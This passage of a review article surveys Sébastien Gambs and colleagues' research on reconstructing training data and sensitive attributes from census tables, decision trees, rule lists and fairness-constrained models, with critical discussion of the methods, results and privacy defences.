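# Sébastien Gambs on reconstructing sensitive data from fair and interpretable models

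## Recovering training data from published results, 2003 to 2012

A reconstruction attack attempts to recover all or part of a dataset from something computed on it, such as a table of statistics or a trained machine learning model. Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), has published on these attacks since 2012, in recent years with Julien Ferry, Ulrich Aïvodji, Marie-José Huguet and Mohamed Siala. According to his UQAM biography, he joined the university in January 2016 and has held the Canada Research Chair in Privacy-preserving and Ethical Analysis of Big Data since December 2017.

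Organisations that use models to make decisions about people face calls to open those models to inspection, or at least to show that they treat men and women alike. These models are trained on personal records. If an organisation releases a model for inspection, what can outsiders learn about the people in those records?

### Models, groups and fairness

A learning algorithm builds a model from training data, a table with one row per person and one column per attribute, such as age or income. Another column, the label, holds the outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A decision tree, one of the simplest models, is a branching series of tests, such as "is income above 30,000?" A new person's attributes determine which branches to follow until they lead to a leaf, the end point that holds the prediction. A decision tree counts as an interpretable model because a person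 can read it from top to bottom.

How much an attacker can do depends on how much of the model is visible. White-box access reveals its full structure and parameters, as when an organisation publishes a decision tree, while black-box access reveals only its predictions.

Sensitive attributes are personal characteristics, such as gender, age or race, that should not drive a decision. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) explains why builders of fair models still keep these attributes in the training data. The law usually prohibits using a sensitive attribute explicitly in the decision itself, so a fair model generally predicts without it. But during training, the algorithm cannot even out the approval rates of two groups without a record of who belongs to which. The finished model therefore depends partly on the sensitive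 attribute and holds some information about it.

What "evening out" means depends on the metric. Statistical parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at nearly the overall rate. Write ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction, s for a group, and t for the unfairness tolerance, the largest gap in rates that the requirement allows. The condition is then

|P(ŷ = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s)| ≤ t, for every group s.

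If a lender approves 40% of all applicants and t is 0.05, each group's approval rate must be between 35% and 45%. Predictive equality applies the same condition to the false positive rate, which is the share of positive predictions among people whose true label is negative. Equal opportunity applies it to the true positive rate, the same share among people whose true label is positive, and equalized odds applies it to both rates.

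### Secret bits from noisy counts

Research on reconstruction began with databases. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim asked how inaccurate a database's answers must be to keep its contents private. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) presents a slightly modernised version of the problem. A database holds records on n people, and the attacker knows everything about them except one secret bit each, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker can ask counting questions, such as how many people with brown hair and an August birthday have the disease, but can't name anyone. Exact answers would still reveal people's secret bits immediately, because a detailed enough description fits only one person. Dinur and Nissim showed that noisy answers can reveal them too.

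In their first attack, the attacker asks every possible counting question, then takes any assignment of secret bits that agrees with all the answers to within the known error. Suppose there are 100 people and every answer is off by at most 5. If an assignment is wrong for more than 20 people, it must be wrong in the same direction for more than 10 of them, say 0 where the truth is 1. One of the questions covered exactly those people. Their true count is above 10, so the published answer is above 5, while the assignment implies a count of 0. The mismatch is more than 5, so the attacker would have rejected the assignment. Any assignment the attacker accepts is therefore right for at least 80 people. In general, with n people and errors of up to αn, the attack recovers all but at most 4αn of the bits.

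The first attack's drawback is that it needs 2 to the power n questions for n people, a 31-digit number for just 100 people. A second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and replaces the exhaustive search with linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method. However, it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of n. For 10,000 people, that means well below 100, or 1% of the total.

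Larger errors do not make people safe, though. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that computes its answers from a random half of the records. No attacker could recover 75% of the secret bits, because half of them were not used, but the answers may still reveal everything about the people in the sampled half.

These results led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output. The probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which guarantees almost no protection. A smaller budget protects people more but requires more noise.

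### The census tables

The US Census Bureau first showed that the threat was practical at scale in 2018, when it attacked its own publications. The result helped persuade the bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

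For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, a table of race lists a single White resident. A table of sex and age for White residents shows that this person is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that he is not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives his record, though no single table contains all of it. For larger blocks, the team wrote every published count as an equation over the unknown records and used a solver to find records that satisfied all the equations.

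A reconstruction that fits the published tables proves little if many others fit them too. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised this objection to an earlier claim by the bureau's researchers that they could reidentify 179 million people, and said the number of possible reconstructions was practically infinite. Abowd and colleagues respond by computing, for each census block, an upper bound on how much any two reconstructions can differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the bound is zero, so exactly one set of records fits the tables. Nationally, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

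This seems to answer Muralidhar for those 97 million people, and an attacker could run the same check without confidential data. But they are less than a third of the population, because blocks with a single solution tend to be small, and the match holds only when ages above 21 are grouped into ranges. The bureau had also swapped some households between places in the recovered file, so even a perfect reconstruction can be wrong about a given resident. The swapping gave limited protection, since within the perfectly reconstructed blocks the team could infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who were not of the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

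The Department of Commerce has since banned this remedy. Its order of June 4, 2026, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), rules out added noise in all new census products and favors coarsening, meaning rounding and grouping. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. In *An American privacy emergency*, a protest that other leading researchers cosigned, Dwork (2026) predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Grouping people into totals already helped protect the 2010 tables, so the policy's effects will depend heavily on how much detail the bureau now removes.

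### Working back from a decision tree

A trained model is also computed from personal records, and a decision tree is rather like a set of census tables. It sorts people into groups, and many software packages print how many fell into each. In *Reconstruction Attack through Classifier Analysis*, Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin (2012), then in Rennes, used this information to try to reconstruct the whole training table. Earlier work by Li and Sarkar had tried to recover only one column, the label.

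The attacker needs white-box access to the tree, the number of training examples of each class in each leaf, and the range of values that each attribute can take. The attacker starts at the top with every attribute's full range and follows one branch down, ruling out values at each test. At the leaf, the attacker writes one row for each training example there, fills it with the remaining ranges, and moves on to the next branch. The result is a probabilistic dataset, a table of the values still possible for each person, which always include the true value.

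Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, illustrate the procedure with four people and three attributes. The first attribute has six possible values (10 to 15), the second has two (0 and 1) and the third has three (1 to 3). Their tree tests the third attribute first. If it equals 1, the branch ends in a leaf with one training example, of class 1. Otherwise the tree tests the first attribute: 10 or 11 leads to a leaf with one example of class 1, and anything from 12 up leads to a leaf with two examples of class 0. Following the three branches gives this table, with the true values in brackets:

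| Person | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 15 (12) | 0 or 1 (0) | 2 or 3 (3) | 0 |
| 2 | 12 to 15 (14) | 0 or 1 (1) | 2 or 3 (2) | 0 |
| 3 | 10 or 11 (11) | 0 or 1 (1) | 2 or 3 (2) | 1 |
| 4 | 10 to 15 (14) | 0 or 1 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 |

The 2012 paper quantifies the leak with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When all the possible values are equally likely, entropy is the logarithm of how many there are, so a cell with one possible value has an entropy of zero. Dividing a cell's entropy after the attack by its entropy before gives the share of uncertainty that remains. Person 3's first attribute went from six possible values to two, so its share is log 2 / log 6, or about 0.387. For persons 1 and 2 the same attribute went from six values to four (log 4 / log 6, about 0.774), and for person 4 it did not change (1). The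 second attribute's share is 1 for everybody because the tree never tests it. The third attribute went from three values to two for the first three people (log 2 / log 3, about 0.631) and to one for person 4 (0).

The twelve ratios add up to about 8.827, so their average is about 0.736. This average is the remaining uncertainty of the reconstruction. A value of 1 would mean that the attacker learned nothing, and 0 would mean that the attacker recovered the whole table. The average gives every cell the same weight, regardless of how many possible values it started with. Dividing the entropy of the whole table after the attack by its entropy before would give a slightly lower figure here, about 0.705, because the untouched second column had little entropy at the start. Neither figure shows how much exposure varies between cells. For example, Person 4's third attribute is completely exposed,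 even though the table keeps nearly three quarters of its uncertainty on average.

Gambs and colleagues tried the attack on real records from Adult, a public dataset with 14 attributes such as age, marital status and whether income exceeds $50,000. They drew 200 records at random and trained trees on growing numbers of them with C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm. Trees trained on more records gave reconstructions closer to the original 200. This is presumably due in part to the set-up, because a record not used in training stays wholly unknown. The claim in the abstract that the attack recovers "a significant part of the original dataset" is generous. The paper reports the result only as a curve, on a scale from 1 down to 0.7, so at least 70% of the uncertainty appears to have remained at the end.

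They also considered an organisation that retrains its tree as new people join the data and publishes both versions. The attacker reconstructs a table from each tree, pads the shorter one with blank rows, and uses a matching algorithm to pair the rows that fit together best. For each pair, the attacker keeps only the values possible in both tables, and resets a cell to unknown if there are none. Combining the two releases lowered the remaining uncertainty by only 0.01 or 0.02.

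Two assumptions limit the method. It treats the cells of the table as independent, so anything the attacker learns must take the form of a shorter list of values for one attribute of one person. This suits decision trees, where every test on a branch restricts a single attribute. It cannot express a fact such as "these two attributes are not both true", which rules out a combination but leaves each attribute free to take either value. Ferry and colleagues had to drop this assumption in 2023 to deal with rule lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules. The method also treats all remaining values as equally likely, which is seldom true of real attributes. An attacker left with an age range of 17 to 90 knows that a working adult is far more likely to be 40 than 90, and so is less uncertain than the logarithm of the number of values implies.

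## How a fairness guarantee helps an attacker guess sensitive attributes, from 2020

Reading a tree branch by branch takes white-box access, but a fair model can leak information even to an attacker who sees only its predictions, because knowing that the model is fair reveals something about the sensitive attributes of the people in its training data. If a lender announces that its model approves men and women at nearly the same rate, an attacker can rule out any guess about who the men and women are that implies very different rates.

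### Hundreds of fairness tests

A company that wants a fair hiring model may not be allowed to hold its applicants' race or HIV status. In *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed that the company keep the non-sensitive columns and the labels, while a trusted third party keeps the sensitive column. The company generates a few hundred random models and sends their predictions to the third party. For each model, the third party calculates the covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. It then tells the company which models have a covariance at or below a set threshold, and the company combines those into its final model.

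Hu and Lan (2020), in *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework*, asked what a curious company could work out from the replies. Each reply shows whether a candidate's covariance is above the threshold, since only those candidates are rejected. The attacker looks for a column of zeros and ones consistent with every reply, much as Dinur and Nissim's attacker looked for secret bits consistent with every count. With 300 candidates, the recovered column was wrong for 21% to 23% of records in a dataset of US communities and one of credit users. Hu and Lan do not report the error rate from always guessing the larger group, so it is hard to tell how much the replies revealed.

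Hu and Lan's two defences randomise the third party's replies. One adds noise to each covariance before comparing it with the threshold, and the other accepts candidates at random, with a higher probability for those with low covariance. In the main tests of these defences, the solver never found a column that agreed with all the replies. The protection is probably weaker than this result suggests, since an attacker could look for the column that disagrees with the fewest replies. Their own improved attack, which solves the problem on random subsets of the candidates and averages the results, took somewhat more noise to defeat.

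*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) points out that even if cryptography hides everything the two parties send each other, the company still receives the fair model and may be able to infer individuals' race from it.

### Correcting a guess

In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, a 2022 preprint that appeared at the security conference IEEE SaTML in 2023, Ferry and colleagues study an attacker who knows only that the final model is fair. That is one constraint instead of several hundred, so this attacker needs a lot of other information:

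- every other column of the training data, and the true labels;
- the model's predictions for the people in it;
- a separate sample from the same population, with the sensitive attributes filled in.

The attacker first trains an ordinary model on the separate sample to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns, then applies it to the target model's training data to get a guess and a confidence score for each person. Ferry and colleagues explain in their conference slides that if the target model is not fair on the guessed groups, some of the guesses are wrong. Reconstruction correction therefore changes the guesses as little as possible to make them consistent with the target model's known fairness.

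Write gᵢ for the first guess about person i (0 or 1), pᵢ for its confidence score and sᵢ for the corrected guess. For statistical parity, the attacker chooses the corrected guesses that minimise

Σ pᵢ |sᵢ − gᵢ|, subject to the parity condition holding for the corrected groups.

Each change therefore carries a penalty equal to the attacker's confidence in the original guess. The raw confidence scores run only from 0.5 to 1, so changing one certain guess would carry a smaller penalty than changing two doubtful ones. To spread the scores out, Ferry and colleagues rescale them and raise them to a power.

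Suppose a lender's model approves five of ten applicants and t is 0.1, so each group's approval rate must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker guesses that group 1 has four approved people and one rejected person, and that group 0 has one approved person and four rejected people, which gives rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Moving one person to the other group can't bring both rates within the limits. Moving an approved person out of group 1 gives 3/4 and 2/6, and moving a rejected person into it gives 4/6 and 1/4. Doing both gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are just within the limits.

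The confidence scores determine who moves. If the least certain approved person in group 1 has a score of 0.1, and the least certain rejected person in group 0 has a score of 0.2, the correction moves both, for a total score of 0.3. Moving three approved people out of group 1 would also leave both groups at 0.5, but the total couldn't be lower, because each of the three has a score of at least 0.1.

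Checking every possible assignment for N people would mean checking 2 to the power N of them, or 1,024 here. Ferry and colleagues avoid this by noting that the approval rates depend only on how many people make each of four kinds of move: approved people into or out of group 1, and rejected people into or out of it. Once the solver has fixed these four numbers, the best option is always to move the people with the lowest scores. In the example, zero to four of the approved people in group 1 can move, which gives five options. The same is true of the four rejected people in group 0. The two remaining people can each move or stay, so there are 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 100 combinations.

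In general, the number of combinations grows no faster than N to the power 4. The shortcut loses no optimal solutions, because if an assignment changed a confident guess and left a doubtful one of the same kind alone, changing the doubtful one instead would give a better solution without affecting either group's rate. In the experiments, the solver took less than a second on average.

### How much the correction gains

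Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on three census datasets. Adult has 45,222 records in this version, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The other two come from the Texas part of the 2018 American Community Survey. ACSPublicCoverage (98,928 records) concerns public health insurance among people on low incomes, and the sensitive attribute is age, split into the youngest quarter and everybody else. ACSIncome (135,924 records) concerns incomes above $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is race, split into white and other. They divided each dataset into thirds for training data, the attacker's separate sample, and a test set for the models.

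They trained fair models with two methods. ExponentiatedGradient builds the fairness requirement into training, and they ran it with 49 values of t from 0 to 0.2. ThresholdOptimizer sets a different cut-off for each group in a finished model, aiming for no gap. They ran the experiments for statistical parity, predictive equality, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and repeated each one 100 times.

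The table gives the share of people whose sensitive attribute the attacker guessed correctly when ThresholdOptimizer was used to enforce statistical parity. The attacker's first guess already uses the model's predictions and the other columns, so any gain from the correction comes from the fairness constraint.

| Dataset | Larger group's share | First guess | Corrected | Corrected, fairness target hidden |
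|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 68% | 81.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| ACSPublicCoverage (age) | about 75% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| ACSIncome (race) | not reported | 71.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |

On Adult, the gain of 4.4 points means about 660 more correct guesses among roughly 15,000 people. With ExponentiatedGradient, gains reached 6 points and grew as the tolerance tightened. Equal opportunity added almost nothing. On Adult, for example, the rate of correct guesses rose from 80.5% to 80.7%. Equal opportunity constrains only people whose true label is positive, who are a minority in these datasets.

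Most of what the attacker knows comes from sources other than the fairness guarantee. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, report that 68% of the people in the 1994 census data behind Adult are male, so always guessing "male" would be right about that often. The attacker's first guess beats that by 13 points, three times what the correction adds. This is not surprising, since one of Adult's columns records whether somebody is a husband or a wife. For ACSPublicCoverage, the 75% figure follows from how the dataset is split.

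The result on ACSIncome is doubtful because always guessing "white" beats even the corrected guess if more than 76.4% of the people in the dataset are white, and the share could be that high for Texas. The first guess may be this poor because the attacker's model gives both groups equal weight in training, which lowers overall accuracy when one group is much larger. Reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy within each group, would have shown whether the attack does better than always guessing the same group, which scores exactly 50%.

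The figures in the table have a further problem. Ferry and colleagues assume that the model doesn't use the sensitive attribute to make predictions, but ThresholdOptimizer needs to know which group a person is in to apply that group's cut-off. An attacker therefore couldn't get its predictions by querying the model with only the other columns, and would need them from some other source. The results for ExponentiatedGradient are better evidence that the attack works, because they don't have this problem and show an effect in the same direction.

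### Hiding the target and adding noise

Hiding which fairness metric the model meets, and how closely, barely hinders the attack. It isn't always possible either, since the requirement may be public law. US employment guidelines, for instance, contain an "80 percent rule" for comparing selection rates between groups. When the metric and tolerance are hidden, the attacker measures the model's unfairness on the separate sample for each metric, picks the metric with the smallest gap, and uses that gap as the tolerance. For models trained to meet statistical parity, this identified the right metric in 95% of runs on Adult, 100% on ACSPublicCoverage and 80% on ACSIncome. The attack's accuracy fell by a point at most, though it varied more between runs (last column of the table).

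Misidentifying the fairness metric can even help the attacker. When the models' true target on the Adult dataset was equal opportunity, the attacker mistook it for predictive equality in 74% of runs. The models also roughly satisfied predictive equality, which constrains many more people, so the attacker's corrected guess of the sensitive attribute was right for 82.8% of people instead of 80.7%.

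Ferry and colleagues also argue that differential privacy can't stop the correction, because it limits how much a model depends on any one record, while the correction uses only statistics about whole groups. In a group of 5,000 people, adding or removing one person changes the approval rate by at most about 0.02 percentage points, so a model can hide each person's influence and still be visibly fair. The reasoning seems right but incomplete, and they did not test it. The noise that differential privacy adds might also make the attacker's first guess worse or the model less fair, and either could change how much the attacker learns.

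Their other point about differential privacy rests on earlier proofs that it is incompatible with a strict fairness guarantee. Suppose a model approves two of five men and two of five women, and the training procedure only releases models with exactly equal rates. If one approved man is removed from the data, the rates become 1/4 and 2/5. The procedure might release this model for the original ten people but never for the remaining nine. Differential privacy only allows the probability of an output to change by a limited factor, and no factor turns zero into a positive number. Allowing some gap between the rates doesn't solve this, because removing one record can still push a model over the limit. However, the conflict is with absolute guarantees, so a procedure that accepts a small chance of missing its fairness target can avoid it.

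Whether inference from group statistics counts as a privacy breach depends on the definition. Under differential privacy, it depends on whether including a person's record makes much difference. If an attacker could guess a woman's gender equally well without her record in the training data, she has lost no privacy by being in it, even if the guess is correct. Aalmoes and colleagues use a broader test, under which an attack is a privacy risk if the attacker learns something they could not have learned without access to the model. The correction seems to be a privacy risk under this test, since it improves on what the attacker could infer from the other columns alone.

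The people in the training data may not be especially exposed. The models in the table were nearly as fair to people outside that data. On Adult, the average gap was 0.005 in the test set and 0.003 in the training data. An attacker could presumably correct guesses about new applicants almost as well. Ferry and colleagues could have checked this on the test set, but they used it only to check the models themselves. If the gains were the same on the test set, releasing the model would expose everybody in the population it describes, and keeping one's record out of the training data would be little protection.

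### Attacks that fairness weakens

Ferry and colleagues conclude that statistical fairness metrics "intrinsically conflict" with the privacy of sensitive attributes, while Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that there are "no conflicts" between the two. They disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they consider different attackers.

In Aalmoes and colleagues' study, the attacker sees only the model's output for a person. If the output is a plain yes or no, the attacker's best rule is to assign approved people to the group with the higher approval rate and rejected people to the other. The balanced accuracy of this rule is ½(1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the two approval rates. Rates of 45% and 35% give a balanced accuracy of 55%, while equal rates give 50%, which is no better than chance. In their experiments on census data, the attack inferred sex with a balanced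 accuracy of 58% from an ordinary model and close to 50% from a fair one, though fairness also reduced the income model's accuracy by 15%.

Both results can hold for the same model. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate, learning that an applicant was approved gives no information about their group. But an attacker who holds the rest of the table can still use the equal rates to rule out a guess that implies rates of 0.8 and 0.2. So the claim by Aalmoes and colleagues in *Leveraging fairness to quantify attribute inference attacks success* that a model's fairness limits the success of any attribute inference attack is too strong if it includes attackers with that much background knowledge. They also object that Ferry and colleagues' attacker needs to know how the company made its model fair, which companies are unlikely to reveal. The results with a hidden target largely answer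 this objection.

The protection also depends on the fairness metric. Aalmoes and colleagues found that equalized odds doesn't provide it, because that metric allows approval rates to differ between groups when the true labels do. If more men than women earn over $50,000, a model with equal error rates will usually predict high incomes for more men, so its output will reveal something about a person's sex. Earlier in 2022, the same team's *Dikaios* had called the effect of fairness algorithms on this kind of privacy "highly variable". Ferry and colleagues use the attack from that paper to make their first guess.

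Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, tested neural networks that classify photos of faces. They tried to infer gender from only the score of a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Their accuracy fell from 56.5% for a biased network to 47.5% for a fair one, where chance is 50%. With white-box access to the network's internal features, accuracy hardly fell, from 83.4% to 82.9%. The fairness intervention evened out the scores but left most of the information about gender inside the network.

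They then gave the black-box attacker the scores of both networks, and accuracy rose to 75.2%. Making a model fair tends to move the scores of the two groups in different directions, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group. An attacker could collect both scores by querying a service before and after its owner fixes a reported bias. Training with differential privacy at a budget of 0.85 cut the attack's accuracy to 57.3%. This is some evidence that noise can protect sensitive attributes in fair models. But it doesn't test Ferry and colleagues' argument, because this attacker uses individual scores rather than a known fairness constraint.

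In Naidu's *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026), the attacker tries to infer the make-up of a model's training data, for example whether it came from men or from women. Naidu proves that the attacker's advantage is at most the model's equalized odds gap multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which reflects how different the two possible populations are. The proposed defence trains a model on one group, then continues training on the other with a penalty for unequal error rates. The attacker compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. With the defence, the difference in accuracy between men and women on California income data fell from 14.3% to 2.5%. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the difference between racial groups rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, even though the equalized odds gap fell by more than half. This is possible because the proof concerns rates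 of positive predictions, whereas the experiments measure accuracy. Some of the improvement on the income data may come simply from training on both groups.

Naidu's result doesn't show that fairness protects individuals, nor does Naidu claim it does. Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that fairness constraints can make it easier to tell whether a particular person was in the training data, which is a different privacy risk from guessing sensitive attributes.

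*Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, including Gambs, 2025) separates research on how fairness interventions affect a model's leakage from research on how attackers can use knowledge of a model's fairness. Ferry and colleagues' study is of the second kind, and it leaves open whether fair models leak more than unfair ones overall. Their attacker benefits from knowing how the groups' approval rates compare. An auditor who published the exact gap between an unfair model's approval rates would also give the attacker a constraint, but none of these studies measured how useful it would be.

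Bendoukha and colleagues apply the idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Some versions designed to be fair require each organisation to report how fair the model is on its own data. An attacker could use these reports to tell who was in unbalanced training data around 20% more accurately than with earlier attacks. They propose encrypting the reports so that the central server can give more weight to fairer updates without reading the figures.

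## What decision trees and rule lists reveal about their training data, from 2023

A published decision tree or rule list can expose information about every column of the training data that it tests, while a fairness guarantee helps an attacker only with the sensitive attribute. In 2012, Gambs and colleagues showed how to reconstruct training data from a decision tree. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, a 2023 preprint that appeared at IEEE SaTML in 2024, extends the attack to rule lists and compares how much different models reveal.

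### Facts that tie attributes together

In a rule list, the first rule that matches a person decides the prediction. Ferry and colleagues give an example with five people and three yes/no attributes. Call them A, B and C. The list is:

- If A and B are both true, predict yes (2 training records, both labelled yes).
- Otherwise, if C is true, predict no (2 records, both labelled no).
- Otherwise, predict yes (1 record, labelled yes).

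The first rule shows that A and B are true for two people. The second shows that C is true for two others, and that A and B can't both be true for them, since the first rule did not match them. The 2012 method cannot represent this last fact because it treats each cell of the table separately.

Ferry and colleagues therefore consider whole tables instead of cells. A possible world is a complete table that agrees with everything the model reveals. A generalized probabilistic dataset gives each possible world a probability. It can express links between rows, for example that no two people share a social security number.

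They measure the attack's success with joint entropy, the uncertainty about all the cells taken together:

remaining uncertainty = H(whole table, after seeing the model) / H(whole table, before seeing it).

If there are W equally likely possible worlds, the joint entropy is log₂ W bits. The joint measure can differ a good deal from the average over cells. Suppose a table has one row and two attributes, the first with two possible values and the second with three. If the attacker learns either attribute, the cell-by-cell average is 0.5. The joint measure is 0.61 if the attacker learns the first attribute, which leaves three of the six possible rows, and 0.39 if the attacker learns the second, which leaves two.

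### Counting profiles

Nobody could list the possible worlds for a real dataset, but for trees and rule lists it is enough to count them. Each record follows one branch or falls under one rule, and this doesn't restrict any other record. The attacker can count the profiles (combinations of attribute values) still possible for each person, then add up the logarithms. For a tree, the entropy after seeing the model is

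Σ Cⱼ log₂ Nⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of training records in leaf j and Nⱼ is the number of profiles that lead there. To get Nⱼ, the attacker multiplies together the numbers of values that the branch leaves open for each attribute.

For a rule list, Nⱼ is the number of profiles that match rule j, and the attacker must subtract those that an earlier rule catches first:

Σ Cⱼ log₂ (Nⱼ − Σ Kₗⱼ), with the inner sum over all earlier rules l < j.

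Kₗⱼ is the number of profiles that match rule j but that rule l catches. The earlier rules can overlap, which complicates the calculation. In the example, all eight profiles match the default rule at the end. The first rule catches two of them. The second rule matches four, but the first rule already catches one of those (A, B and C all true), so the second catches only three. That leaves 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 for the default rule.

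| Person | True profile (A, B, C) | Rule | Profiles still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | First | 110, 111 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | First | 110, 111 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | Second | 001, 011, 101 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | Second | 001, 011, 101 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | Default | 000, 010, 100 |

Ferry and colleagues don't calculate the measure for this example, but it follows from their formula. Two people have two possible profiles each and three people have three, so there are 2² × 3³ = 108 possible worlds. The entropy is 2 + 3 × log₂ 3, or about 6.75 bits. It was 15 bits at the start, because there are five people with three yes/no attributes each, so about 0.45 of the original uncertainty remains. The cell-by-cell measure gives 8/15, or about 0.53, because it doesn't account for the link between A and B.

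Long rule lists take more computation to analyse than trees because of the corrections for overlap. Ferry and colleagues describe this computation as factorial in the number of rules. Their recursion seems to need less, since the work only doubles with each added rule, and a list of ten rules needs about 1,000 counts.

Ferry and colleagues also argue that the subtracted term shows that rule lists hold more information than trees of equivalent size, but this depends on what counts as equivalent. A tree that tests C first, then A if C is true, then B if A is also true, makes the same predictions as the example list. For the same five people, the tree leaves 5 bits of entropy and the list leaves 6.75, so the tree reveals more in this example. They did not compare the two kinds of model experimentally, because a fair comparison would need optimal lists with rules as long as the tree's branches,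 which are very hard to compute.

### Optimal and greedy models

Gambs and his co-authors compared two ways of building the same kind of model. A greedy algorithm adds one test at a time, always choosing the one that looks best at that point. An optimal algorithm searches for the most accurate model within a size limit. For trees, they used the greedy algorithm in the software library scikit-learn and DL8.5 as the optimal one. For rule lists, they wrote their own greedy algorithm and used CORELS as the optimal one.

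Gambs and his colleagues used data from Adult and COMPAS, which has 7,214 records of criminal defendants in Florida. They turned every attribute into yes/no columns, 24 for Adult and 27 for COMPAS. They used only a tenth of Adult's 48,842 records because DL8.5 could not handle more within one hour and 12 GB of memory. They trained on 80% of the records, varying the maximum depth from 1 to 10 and the minimum share of records in each leaf or rule from 1% to 5%, and averaged the results over five random splits.

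Optimal models revealed more about the training data than non-optimal models of the same size, but less than non-optimal models with the same accuracy on that data. Plots in Ferry's doctoral thesis, *Addressing Interpretability Fairness & Privacy in Machine Learning Through Combinatorial Optimization Methods* (2023), show that as the trees grew, the remaining uncertainty fell from about 0.95 to about 0.70 on Adult and 0.75 on COMPAS. For rule lists it fell only to about 0.84.

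Every test concerns one yes/no column, so each test on a person's path reveals only one of that person's cells. The remaining uncertainty is the share of cells that the model never tested. A value of 0.70 on Adult means that the average record went through about 7 of 24 possible tests.

Ferry and colleagues suggest that greedy algorithms make locally attractive choices that turn out to be unnecessary, so they need more tests to reach a given accuracy, and each extra test reveals something about the training data. When greedy and optimal models are the same size, which one reveals more depends on how many people reach the later tests. A greedy rule list may cover a large share of the records with its first rules, so those people go through only one or two tests. The optimal lists seem to send more people further down, which reveals more about them but also makes better predictions.

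Optimal models don't always have the advantage in practice. When both kinds of tree had the same depth and leaf-size limits, the greedy trees revealed more on Adult, where they grew much larger than the optimal ones, but less on COMPAS. These comparisons also measure accuracy on the training data, so the gap could be smaller for people outside that data.

The experiments also do not test the paper's main theoretical advance. Each rule used a single column to keep the search manageable. Failing to match "if A" means only that A is false, so the rules never link two attributes. The cell-by-cell measure from 2012 would therefore have given the same results.

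### Uneven exposure

Exposure varied widely between people, which averages don't show. With the largest optimal rule lists on Adult, the least exposed people kept over 95% of the initial uncertainty about their records, while the most exposed kept less than 60%. Path length explains both figures. A record that matches the first rule has one known cell out of 24, which leaves 23/24 of the uncertainty, or about 96%. A record that reaches the tenth rule has ten known cells, which leaves 14/24, or about 58%.

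Even the most exposed people still have 2¹⁴ possible profiles each, or more than 16,000. Each rule also had to cover at least 1% of the about 3,900 training records, so at least 39 people shared each rule, and the attacker's reconstruction gives all of them the same known cells. A tree grown without such a limit can have leaves with only one person.

Ferry and colleagues did not check whether the exposed people belong disproportionately to particular groups. This seems worth checking, since a model may need more tests to classify people who are unusual in the data. Ferry's thesis proposes that learning algorithms could limit the total leak or spread it more evenly between people or groups.

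The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the yes/no columns in the Adult dataset are not independent. A category such as marital status becomes several columns, exactly one of which is true for each person (a one-hot encoding). Ferry and colleagues' formula multiplies the number of possible values in each column, so it counts impossible combinations, such as being both married and divorced. The reported figures closely fit 23/24 and 14/24, so the experiments probably counted these combinations too.

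Suppose an attribute has four categories, each with its own column. The formula starts with 16 combinations (4 bits), but only four (2 bits) are possible. If the tree shows that one column is true, the attacker knows the whole attribute, but the formula still gives 75% of the uncertainty as remaining. If the tree shows that one column is false, three categories remain and the correct figure is 79%, not 75%. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the remaining uncertainty, and the overall effect on the results is unclear. The later attack in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) avoids the problem by requiring exactly one true column in each group.

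### From a row to a named person

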